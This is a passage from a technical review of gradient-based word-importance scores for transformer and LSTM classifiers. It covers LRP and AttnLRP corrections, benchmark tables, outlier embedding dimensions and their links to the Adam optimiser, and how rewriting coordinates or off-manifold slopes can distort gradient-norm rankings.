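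Their repair changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the attention weights and the factor 1/√(v + ε) as constants, then computes gradient × input as usual. In PyTorch this takes a few calls to `detach`. In the four-dimensional example, holding the scale constant changes the gradient to (3, −1, −1, −1). The word's score becomes 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, which is exactly how much the logit falls when the word's embedding is set to zero. The exact match is specific to this example, and in a real network it would be approximate at best.

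This is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, a method from 2015 that passes the output score backward through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

To test the repair, Ali and colleagues replaced every token in a text with an "unknown" token, then restored the original tokens from highest-scoring to lowest. With better scores, the probability of the correct class should rise sooner, which gives a larger area under the curve.

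| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation scale fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from layer normalisation. On SST-2, fixing the attention weights as well added only 0.001. But plain gradient × input was already far better than a random order, so it is useful on at least some transformers.

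For image models, Mehri and colleagues tested a similar fix that also changes how the gradient passes through activation functions. It raised the average score of plain gradient × input in an erasure test only slightly, from 37.0 to 38.1. A method that combines the scores of all layers improved much more, from 48.1 to 62.8.

### AttnLRP

Fixing the attention weights means that a token gets no credit for attracting attention to itself or to other tokens. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, restore this part. Their method keeps the fixed scale for layer normalisation but adds two rules for attention:

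- **Products:** when the network multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the score.
- **Softmax:** the score passes through the softmax by gradient × input. Some of it may get lost, because a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example why scores for products need halving. Multiplying an input of 3 by weights of 4 and 5 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Gradient × input scores the input at 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key.

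Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters by replacing tokens in order of their scores. They measured the area between the curve for replacing the lowest-scoring tokens first and the curve for replacing the highest-scoring first.

| Method | IMDB reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
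| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient × input was barely better than random on Llama, even though Llama does not normalise the embeddings before they enter the residual path. Something other than the exact cancellation at the input must therefore contribute to the method's failure. Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to noisy gradients in deep networks.

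### Later tests and successors

These are erasure tests and have all the problems of such tests. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used a grammar test instead. They explained why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. For the gradient norm, the table shows the better result of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. ALTI-Logit divides the final logit among the layers and tokens that contributed to it.

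| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |

On BERT, the gradient norm did as well as AttnLRP and far better than gradient × input, which agrees with the results from the planted shortcuts. On Llama, the gradient norm was only slightly better than random. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method varies so much between model families. The test also assumes that the model relied on the subject, but another word may have shown whether the subject was singular or plural.

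They also show that AttnLRP, like the earlier repair, is equivalent to gradient × input on a network with a few modified layers, so it needs no special backward pass. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that AttnLRP's rule for products is flawed because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs score 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). The function is the same either way, and setting any input to zero lowers the result by 24 in both cases.

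You and colleagues also compared the scores for BERT with the effect of removing each token. On SST, the average correlation was 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' rules, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDB, Ali and colleagues' rules and AttnLRP were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed tokens cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better than those rules on SST and worse on IMDB. So AttnLRP's more complete treatment of attention is not clearly better for BERT, although it was for Llama 2.

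Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, keeps the fixed normalisation scale and the halved products but changes the softmax rule. Suppose two tokens carry the same information and each gets half of the attention. Lowering one token's attention score shifts weight to the other, so the output stays the same and both scores have a gradient of zero. GIM computes the softmax gradient as if attention were spread more evenly, which preserves some of the signal.

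For Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient × input, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. Removing GIM's fixed normalisation scale lowered its comprehensiveness to 0.36, while removing its new softmax rule lowered it only to 0.68. Layer normalisation therefore matters in this model too, even though the embeddings do not cancel exactly. But for Qwen 2.5 3B on the same dataset, removing the fixed scale raised GIM's comprehensiveness from 0.61 to 0.67.

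*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP violate conservation because they ignore position encodings, so it adds scores for position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the computation graph that automatic differentiation software already builds, so users don't need a separate implementation for each model.

### Why the norm survives

When ∇f · s = 0, the gradient is perpendicular to s but can still be long. In the four-dimensional example, the gradient (2, −2, 0, 0) is perpendicular to (2, 2, 0, 0) and has a length of 2.83. This length stays the same when p + q becomes ten times smaller, whereas gradient × input changes from −2 to −0.2.

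Layer normalisation removes only two directions from the gradient. One is (1, …, 1), because layer normalisation subtracts the mean, and the other is the direction of s after that subtraction. In BERT, the output can still change in the other 766 of 768 directions. *Observable Propagation* describes both removals as having relatively little effect on the gradient's length.

Gradient × input, by contrast, uses only the slope along w. If the word embedding makes up most of s, w points in nearly the same direction as s, along which the slope is zero. The score can therefore be close to zero even for a word that determines the prediction.

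The norm still depends on the scale of s. Halving s doubles the norm without changing the output, so a token can get a higher score just because its summed vector is short.

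## Are some embedding dimensions more important than others?

The usual norms apply the same rule to every dimension of a gradient. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Intrinsic Dimension via Information Bottleneck for Explainable Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, object that this often assumes all dimensions are equally important, and they present evidence from BERT that only some of them matter. Other studies of transformers have also found a few dimensions that stand out. But nearly every study defines "important" differently, and few of them measure the input-embedding gradients that word scores use.

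### Gradients in a review classifier

Cheng and colleagues worked on aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task of judging the opinion that a sentence expresses about one named feature. For example, "delicious food but slow service" is positive about the food and negative about the service. Their classifier, BERT-SPC, takes the sentence and the feature as input and classifies the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. They trained it on four datasets of reviews, one about laptops and three about restaurants.

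They first plotted the slopes for individual dimensions and found that a few were much larger than the rest. The slopes were also considerably larger for opinion words than for other words, as one would hope from any gradient-based word score.

They then ranked the dimensions by gradient and used only the top k to predict the sentiment. In most cases, the top 100 to 300 dimensions gave results similar to those from all 768, and sometimes better ones.

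Finally, they listed the 100 highest-ranked dimensions for every sample. In each dataset, about 80 dimensions made the list for more than half of the samples. Dimension 401 made it for 89% of the samples in Res14, one of the restaurant datasets. The leading three dimensions were:

| Dataset | Leading dimensions |
|---|---|
| Lap14 (laptops) | 145, 124, 401 |
| Res14 (restaurants) | 443, 175, 401 |
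| Res15 (restaurants) | 401, 168, 218 |
| Res16 (restaurants) | 419, 145, 219 |

Cheng and colleagues stress that the important dimensions vary between datasets, and they use this to motivate a method that learns a small set of dimensions for each one. But the lists also overlap much more than chance would predict. Four of the six pairs of lists share a dimension, whereas two random lists of three dimensions out of 768 would share one about once in 85 tries. The overlap is probably because all four classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT.

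### What the ranking can and cannot show

Uneven slopes in a single text are weak evidence that some dimensions matter more than others. If a token's 768 slopes were independent random draws from the same bell curve, no dimension would be special, but the largest slope would still be about five times the median. The top 100 slopes would account for about half of the squared L2 norm, and the top 300 for about 86%.

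Dimension 401 makes the top 100 in 89% of samples. If the ranking were random, it would do so in only 13%, so something about this dimension must be the same from one review to the next.

The slope along a coordinate can be steep for reasons unrelated to sentiment. BERT's first layer normalisation multiplies coordinate j by a constant γ_j, which is the same for every text. If the software takes the gradient before this step, a large γ_j steepens the slope along coordinate j in every review. A slope may also be steep only because the coordinate varies little and the network needs a large weight to use it.

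The top-k result is partly circular. By the first-order approximation, changing the dimensions with the smallest slopes affects the output least, so leaving them out should do little damage. More importantly, Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with k randomly chosen dimensions. Without that comparison, the result could mean either that the top dimensions are special or that BERT stores the same information many times over.

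There is good evidence of such redundancy in BERT's last layer. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned BERT in the usual way and then gave the classifier only two or three coordinates of the final vector. They tried many random sets, picked the best on validation data and tested those on new data. On SST-2, accuracy was 94.8% with all 768 coordinates and between 94.2% and 94.8% with the five best pairs.

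When Fukuhata and Kano tried only 75 random sets of three dimensions, the best five still reached between 92.9% and 94.3%, so at least one set in 15 was nearly sufficient for that task. Harder tasks needed more dimensions. On MNLI, where the model decides how two sentences are logically related, the best pair reached 75.1%, compared with 83.2% for all dimensions. Some single dimensions also mattered more than others, since removing them from a good set of three caused a large drop.

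These coordinates come from the end of the network, where fine-tuning has already turned the text into something close to an answer, so the input may not have the same redundancy. The experiment still shows why a random comparison is necessary. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) includes one for vectors that represent whole texts. The study shortened the vectors by keeping the first d dimensions, and keeping d random dimensions instead did not meaningfully change its results.

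### Outlier dimensions

Other research looks for dimensions that stand out in a model's weights or activations rather than its gradients. An activation is a number the network computes for a particular text, whereas a weight stays fixed after training.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the layer normalisation weights, γ and β. In BERT-base, both were at least three standard deviations from the average at dimensions 308 and 381 in at least half of the layers. They set γ and β to zero at these two dimensions in all 12 layers. This changes 48 of the model's 110 million weights and removes the two dimensions from every layer's output.

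| Model | MNLI accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84.1 | 92.5 |
| Two random dimensions disabled | 84.4 | 92.6 |
| 308 and 381 disabled after fine-tuning | 56.2 | 71.7 |
| 308 and 381 disabled before fine-tuning | 82.7 | 90.8 |

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with five fine-tuning runs. Disabling the outlier dimensions reduced accuracy on MNLI from an average of 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect.

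By this measure the two dimensions are very important to a model that has learned to depend on them, but a model fine-tuned without them does almost as well. Their importance also varies with the task. Disabling dimension 308 alone lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity but by only 0.6 points on SST-2.

Neither 308 nor 381 is among the leading dimensions that Cheng and colleagues found, although both groups used the same version of BERT. Both dimensions could still be in the top 100, but the dimensions whose removal does the most damage are evidently not the ones with the steepest slopes. One reason may be that the damage happens deeper in the network. In preliminary experiments, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the input-embedding weights at the outlier positions and saw no significant change in performance.

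A single dimension can also dominate the similarity between activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88% of the average similarity between random tokens. Without that dimension, the similarities of the same pairs were almost unrelated to the original ones (r² = 0.046). In BERT's input embedding layer, however, the similarities barely changed after removing the top dimension (r² = 0.999) or the top five (r² = 0.997).

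Timkey and van Schijndel also set one dimension at a time to zero in a single layer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity differed from those that most affected the predictions. The mismatch was fairly mild for BERT's last layer but extreme for XLNet, another transformer, where one dimension accounted for nearly all of the similarity and had almost no influence on the predictions. They recommend standardising each dimension before comparing vectors, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

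This is consistent with the damage that Kovaleva and colleagues found, because they disabled a dimension in every layer at once. When they disabled the outliers only in the last layer, the model was not disrupted either.

Puccetti and colleagues found that the activations of these dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa correlate with how often a token occurred in the pretraining data. Disabling the dimensions also removed a common attention pattern in which many tokens attend to punctuation and to the markers at the start and end of a text. These roles seem to have little to do with sentiment, but the dimensions can still be relevant to a prediction. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in some fine-tuned models they contain enough information for a linear classifier to separate the classes.

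Newer models also have outlier dimensions. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last-layer activations of eight generative models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers out of several thousand dimensions. Setting the 38 outliers in a Qwen model to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%, while setting 38 random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Setting the four outliers in an OPT model to zero hardly changed its accuracy.

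In most of these models, the outliers raised the scores of very common tokens such as "the". Macocco and colleagues distinguish the outliers from massive activations, which are even larger and appear only at particular tokens, often the first. Each model has about four massive activations.

A few dimensions can be extreme without accounting for most of the variance in a model's hidden activations. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of this variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five together accounted for about 19%.

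### Do single coordinates carry meaning?

A coordinate can also be important because it corresponds to a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. The case for preferring the L2 norm to the L1 norm assumed that coordinates have no such meaning.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this assumption on the activations of 12 language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the coordinate of another model that correlated with it best, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model's axes at random, which preserves all distances between the vectors but mixes the coordinates.

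Rotating the original axes lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, and the correlation fell for all 12 pairs of models, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Correlations with linguistic features, such as grammaticality and the emotional tone of words, fell by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. But a rotation chosen to fit the features gave much higher correlations than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical", meaning that a single coordinate is slightly more informative than a random direction but far less informative than the best direction.

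So the assumption behind the L2 norm is slightly inaccurate. The study also leaves out the embedding layer, whose gradients are used to compute word scores.

### Why training makes some coordinates stand out

In theory, the coordinates inside a transformer should be interchangeable. Each layer multiplies a token's vector by weight matrices, so if we rotated the axes and changed all the matrices to match, the model would give nearly the same outputs. Yet real models have special coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed them to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they confidently ruled out layer normalisation and rounding in the arithmetic as causes.

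An optimiser sets how far each weight moves after every batch of training data. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight in proportion to its slope. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's slopes have recently been. Because Adam scales each weight's step separately, its updates depend on the choice of axes.

If two weights have slopes of 5 and 12, SGD moves along the direction (5, 12). On its first step, Adam divides each slope by its own size, so it moves both weights by the same amount, in a direction about 22 degrees away from SGD's. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (13, 0), SGD makes the same move as before, but Adam now moves along the gradient too, because the second slope is zero. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the problem is the same.

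Several experiments support this account. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a 12-million-parameter model that developed special coordinates when trained with Adam but not with SGD. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) proposes a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before scaling them, which effectively eliminated the outlier activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. *S2D* (2026) treats the extreme sizes as preventable artefacts of this kind of training.

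Adam is probably not the whole cause of massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes architectural changes that make activations much smaller even with Adam. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models received a separate, protected channel for producing their answers, and the massive activations reappeared inside it. That suggests they do something useful for the model.

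Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose a possible use in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, one of the few studies here that measure gradients. In many language models, later tokens attend heavily to the first one. During training, gradients from all those tokens flow back to it. At the input to the attention step, the training-loss gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

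Normalisation shrinks the gradient more for longer vectors, so a massive activation weakens the gradient that passes back through the first token. When Chen and colleagues changed the network to weaken this gradient in another way, the massive activations shrank, but the first token still received heavy attention. In this case, a larger activation goes with a smaller gradient, so ranking vectors by activation could give nearly the reverse of ranking them by gradient.

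These explanations can be combined. The network may benefit from a large value somewhere, and Adam may concentrate that value in a single coordinate. The choice of coordinate seems to be accidental. Puccetti and colleagues examined a BERT that other researchers had trained from a different random start, and its outliers were at dimensions 218 and 674 instead of 308 and 381. The number 401 likewise probably has no significance outside the one pretrained BERT that Cheng and colleagues used.

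The special role of the coordinates develops mostly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training data. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the advantage was 0.014.

### Which inequality affects a word score

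The L2 norm gives dimensions with steeper slopes more influence on the score. It squares the slopes, so a slope of 3 adds nine times as much to the squared total as a slope of 1. If dimension 401 has steep slopes, it already counts for more than most. Slopes of equal size count equally, so 0.3 on dimension 401 adds as much as 0.3 on any other dimension.

Norms do count the leading dimensions, so the objection to them must be that they also count slopes unrelated to how the model used the word. Even if each of these slopes is small, there are so many that together they could matter.

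Suppose that 100 dimensions are relevant to the task and the other 668 are not, and that two words have these slopes:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on each of the 100 relevant dimensions | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Slope on each of the 668 other dimensions | 0 | 0.1 |
| L2 norm, relevant dimensions only | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| L2 norm, all dimensions | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| L1 norm, all dimensions | 30 | 86.8 |

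Word A should rank first, but the L2 norm over all dimensions ranks word B slightly higher. The L1 norm does worse because it gives more weight to the many small slopes.

The ranking changes only because the irrelevant slopes differ between the two words. If they made up the same share of every word's squared L2 norm, removing them would leave the order unchanged. The preliminary analysis by Cheng and colleagues doesn't show which case applies, because it counts dimensions and does not compare the ranking of words with and without them. The extra dimensions did little harm in at least one setting, where the norm over all of BERT's dimensions nearly always ranked a single planted token first.

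Small slopes may also matter. If word B's embedding changed by 0.1 on every coordinate, each time in the direction that raises the output, the 668 coordinates with small slopes would together raise the output by about 6.7, and the 100 with larger slopes by only 2. Whether small slopes matter in practice depends on whether the embeddings of real words ever differ in this way.

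## Why can the length of a gradient mislead about a word?

The length of a gradient gives equal weight to every direction in embedding space, which can mislead for two reasons. First, the length depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its embeddings, and changing those coordinates can change how the words rank in importance without changing any prediction. Second, real words hardly differ along some directions, so a steep slope in those directions reveals little about how the model treats text.

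### Same predictions, different gradients

Take an LSTM, whose first operation multiplies each embedding e by a weight matrix W. Replace every embedding with Ae, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The first operation now computes WA⁻¹Ae = We, as before, so the new model gives the same output for every text. But a step δ in the new coordinates has the effect that A⁻¹δ had in the old ones, so a token's gradient changes from g to

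g′ = A⁻ᵀg

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A.

Suppose two words have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). The first word ranks higher, with a norm of 3 against 2. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10, the gradients become (0.3, 0) and (0, 2). The second word then ranks higher, with a norm of 2 against 0.3.

Such rewrites can produce any ranking of the words. If the gradients of a sentence's words are linearly independent, as they normally are for 20 tokens and hundreds of dimensions, we can choose a matrix A that gives them any lengths we want.

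In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves a similar result for gradients with respect to a transformer's weights. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged but rescales the gradients of both sets of weights. Developers sometimes use the size of these gradients to decide which heads to remove. In Kim's most extreme test, two versions of one SST-2 classifier made identical predictions, but using gradient size to choose heads removed partly different ones from each, leaving one version with 50.92% accuracy and the other with 94.84%.

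Kim exempts gradients with respect to the input, because they depend only on the function the network computes. This exemption does not cover word embeddings, because the input to a language model is a sequence of token numbers. The embeddings are weights that the model looks up, so a rewrite can change them.

### Stretches, rotations and shifts

Gradient × input is unaffected by the matrix A, because the change in the gradient cancels the change in the embedding:

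g′ · e′ = (A⁻ᵀg) · (Ae) = g · e

If the first word has the embedding (1, 0.5), its score is 3 × 1 = 3 before the stretch and 0.3 × 10 = 3 after it.

But gradient × input depends on which input value counts as zero. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant to every input of an image classifier and adjusted the biases of its first layer to compensate. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but gradient × input changed. By choosing the constant, they could make a checkerboard pattern appear in the heatmap for a handwritten digit.

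The same trick works on embeddings. If we add (0, −2) to every embedding in the three-word example and correct the bias, the score of "dull" stays at 3.0, "film" falls from 0.3 to −2.1, and "plot" rises from 0.2 to 4.2, moving from last place to first. Integrated gradients avoid the problem if the baseline is a real entry in the embedding table, such as the mask token, because the baseline shifts along with the words.

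Rotating the axes can change a gradient's L1 norm but not its L2 norm, so it can reverse the ranking of two words by L1 norm. The gradients (3, 0) and (1.8, 1.8) have L1 norms of 3 and 3.6. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they become (2.12, −2.12) and (2.55, 0), with L1 norms of 4.24 and 2.55. Their L2 norms are 3 and 2.55 before and after the rotation.

| Change to all embeddings | L2 norm | L1 norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients from mask token |
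|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the axes | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Stretch one coordinate | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add a constant vector | Same | Same | Changes | Same |

The L1 norm's weakness is often harmless. After a random rotation of a 768-dimensional gradient, the L1 norm is about 22 times the L2 norm, usually to within 1% or 2%. The two norms therefore rank words almost identically unless some words have gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. The L1 norm is still used for generative models, for example as a baseline in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025).

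Passing these checks does not make a score correct. Gradient × input is unaffected by stretches and rotations, yet it did badly on BERT.

### Is there a right way to measure length?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, studied the same ambiguity at the output end of the network. A generative model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has an output vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves these products unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every invertible matrix A. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary lengths and angles to be meaningful.

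They propose to choose a geometry by its treatment of concepts. Language and gender can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, so the directions for the two concepts should be perpendicular. They also assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept tells us little about the other. These requirements lead to a family of inner products, from which they use

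⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors. Under this inner product, a difference between two words counts as large if it is large compared with how much the vocabulary varies in that direction. In a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The requirements leave one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Park and colleagues also studied output vectors, whereas word scores use input embeddings. Their argument that training does not single out a geometry is better supported than their choice of a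 replacement.

### What training and normalisation settle

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that if a quantity changes when someone rewrites a model without changing its function, it belongs to the particular set of weights and not to the function. They accept that the geometry of a trained model, with its fixed coordinates, is a fact about that model. But anyone who wants to claim more should show that the quantity is stable across training runs.

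For debugging, fixed coordinates guarantee a definite ranking of words, but that ranking could be wrong. The stretched model and the original respond to every text in the same way, so they rely on the same words. If their gradient norms rank the words differently, at least one ranking is wrong.

Training makes some coordinate systems more likely than others. It usually starts with random embeddings that have the same scale on every coordinate, so a tenfold difference would have to develop during training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favor Euclidean geometry even though the training objective does not. Extreme stretches are therefore less of a concern in practice, but the remaining differences in scale may still cause problems.

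For transformers, there is a stronger defence of gradient length, because normalisation can prevent later weights from undoing a stretch of the embedding coordinates. Consider three words with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in a model that divides each vector by its length. If we stretch the first coordinate tenfold, the first two words still become (1, 0) and (0, 1) after normalisation, so the next weight matrix must stay the same to preserve their outputs. But the third word changes from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.995, 0.0995), and the unchanged matrix cannot correct this. A model without normalisation could undo the stretch for all three words.

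*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer's hidden vectors can still be rotated without changing the model's output if it uses RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length without first subtracting the mean. Rotating a vector keeps its length, so normalisation gives a rotated version of the old result, and the weight matrices that produce and use these vectors can absorb the rotation. LayerNorm allows fewer rotations because subtracting the mean singles out the direction (1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

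Multiplying the embeddings and the output of every layer by the same constant also leaves the model's output unchanged, apart from a small effect of the ε in the normalisation. This rescales all gradients in a text equally. Both kinds of rewrite preserve the L2 ranking of words, so the ranking is better justified in transformers than in LSTMs.

This agrees with the results on planted shortcuts, where the L2 norm generally did better on BERT than on the LSTM. But those experiments did not vary the coordinates, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

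Normalisation limits the rewrites that preserve a model's output, but steps of equal length may still differ in their relevance to language. Users of the norm often assume that they don't. *MASE* (2025), a method for estimating gradients, calls the Euclidean space of the embeddings the natural place to define saliency. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) justify the L2 norm as the largest effect a step of fixed length can have. They justify one of their scores as an average over steps that weights all directions equally, though real words need not differ equally in all directions.

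### Directions in which words do not differ

Suppose the second coordinate is zero in every embedding in the vocabulary. Replacing one word with another can then change only the first coordinate, so the slope along the second is irrelevant to real text. If two words have the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 4), their norms are about 3.2 and 4.1, so the second word ranks first. But along the first coordinate, the first word has the larger slope, 3 compared with 1.

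Real inputs occupy a region of embedding space called the manifold. The second coordinate here is an off-manifold direction, which means that real inputs hardly vary along it.

Ashkboos and colleagues create such a direction when they prepare a LayerNorm model for rotation. They subtract the mean from every embedding and every layer's output, then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The model's output stays the same for every text. But adding the same amount to all of a token's coordinates, which had no effect before, now generally changes the output. The gradient therefore gains a component along (1, …, 1), although the embeddings no longer vary in that direction. One such direction among hundreds probably matters little, but many could distort the gradient's norm.

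Harbecke takes the stricter view that gradient methods have no theoretical justification for text, because no text corresponds to the points just beside a word's embedding. Harbecke allows that local slopes may still sometimes indicate a model's wider behaviour, and the norm's success on BERT suggests that they sometimes do. Slopes towards other words are more likely to be informative than slopes in directions where no word lies.

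### Why off-manifold slopes can be steep

One might expect a network to be flat in directions that never occur in its training data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove the opposite for a simple case. Their network is

N(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + u_m ReLU(w_m · x)

with d input dimensions and m hidden units. All training inputs lie in a flat subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ off-manifold dimensions.

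Training starts from random weight vectors w₁, …, w_m, and each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training inputs to them. These inputs have no off-manifold part, so the off-manifold part of each weight vector keeps its random starting value. The network's gradient at any input is a signed sum of the weight vectors of its active units, so it includes these random values.

If k of the m units are active, the off-manifold part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

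√(kℓ / 2md)

when ℓ is large. With half the units active and half the dimensions off-manifold, this is about 0.35. In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) estimate that slopes between real inputs should average only about 1/√d, because such inputs typically lie about √d apart. For 768 dimensions, that is about 0.04. The estimate ignores constant factors, but it suggests that leftover slopes could dominate the length of the gradient.

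These slopes depend on how the network was trained. Smaller starting weights make them smaller, and so does L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, less than 1% of its starting value remains after 50,000 steps.

Real language models also differ from this setting. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on only the first layer. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its steps can leave the subspace of the training data and change the leftover weights. A vocabulary also usually has far more words than dimensions, so its embeddings vary at least a little in every direction. The theorem shows that steep off-manifold slopes can arise, but not how large they are in BERT or an LSTM.

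### Discarding the largest gradients

Melamed and Caruana based a method for text on this theory. They used an LSTM that classifies IMDB reviews. Each review had 500 tokens with 64 dimensions per token, so the input had 32,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, showed that about 4,000 directions contained 95% of the variance and about 6,000 contained practically all of it.

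Much of this gap may come from padding. A 200-token review is padded with 300 copies of the same embedding, which fill 19,200 of its 32,000 coordinates. Melamed and Caruana acknowledge that the text alone should have fewer off-manifold dimensions. The analysis also cannot find more directions than there are reviews in the sample, so a small sample would exaggerate the gap further.

The first of their method's two filters removes words with large gradient norms, on the theory that such gradients are mostly off-manifold. For IMDB, they set the threshold at 0.1 on a normalised scale, where a histogram of the norms showed a gap.

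The second filter uses extra classifiers trained on the same data from different random starts. The leftover slopes in two such networks come from unrelated random numbers. Melamed and Caruana prove that, in the two-layer case, these slopes point in nearly perpendicular directions. Slopes that the networks learned from the data should point in more similar directions. For each remaining word, the method computes the cosine similarity between its gradient in the original classifier and its gradient in each of the others, ignoring signs. The ten words with the highest average similarity become the explanation.

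This nearly reverses the usual procedure, since the words with the longest gradients can never be chosen. Melamed and Caruana illustrate the difference with a negative review of a Steven Seagal film. The ten words with the longest gradients look neutral, even in context, while their method picks words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot".

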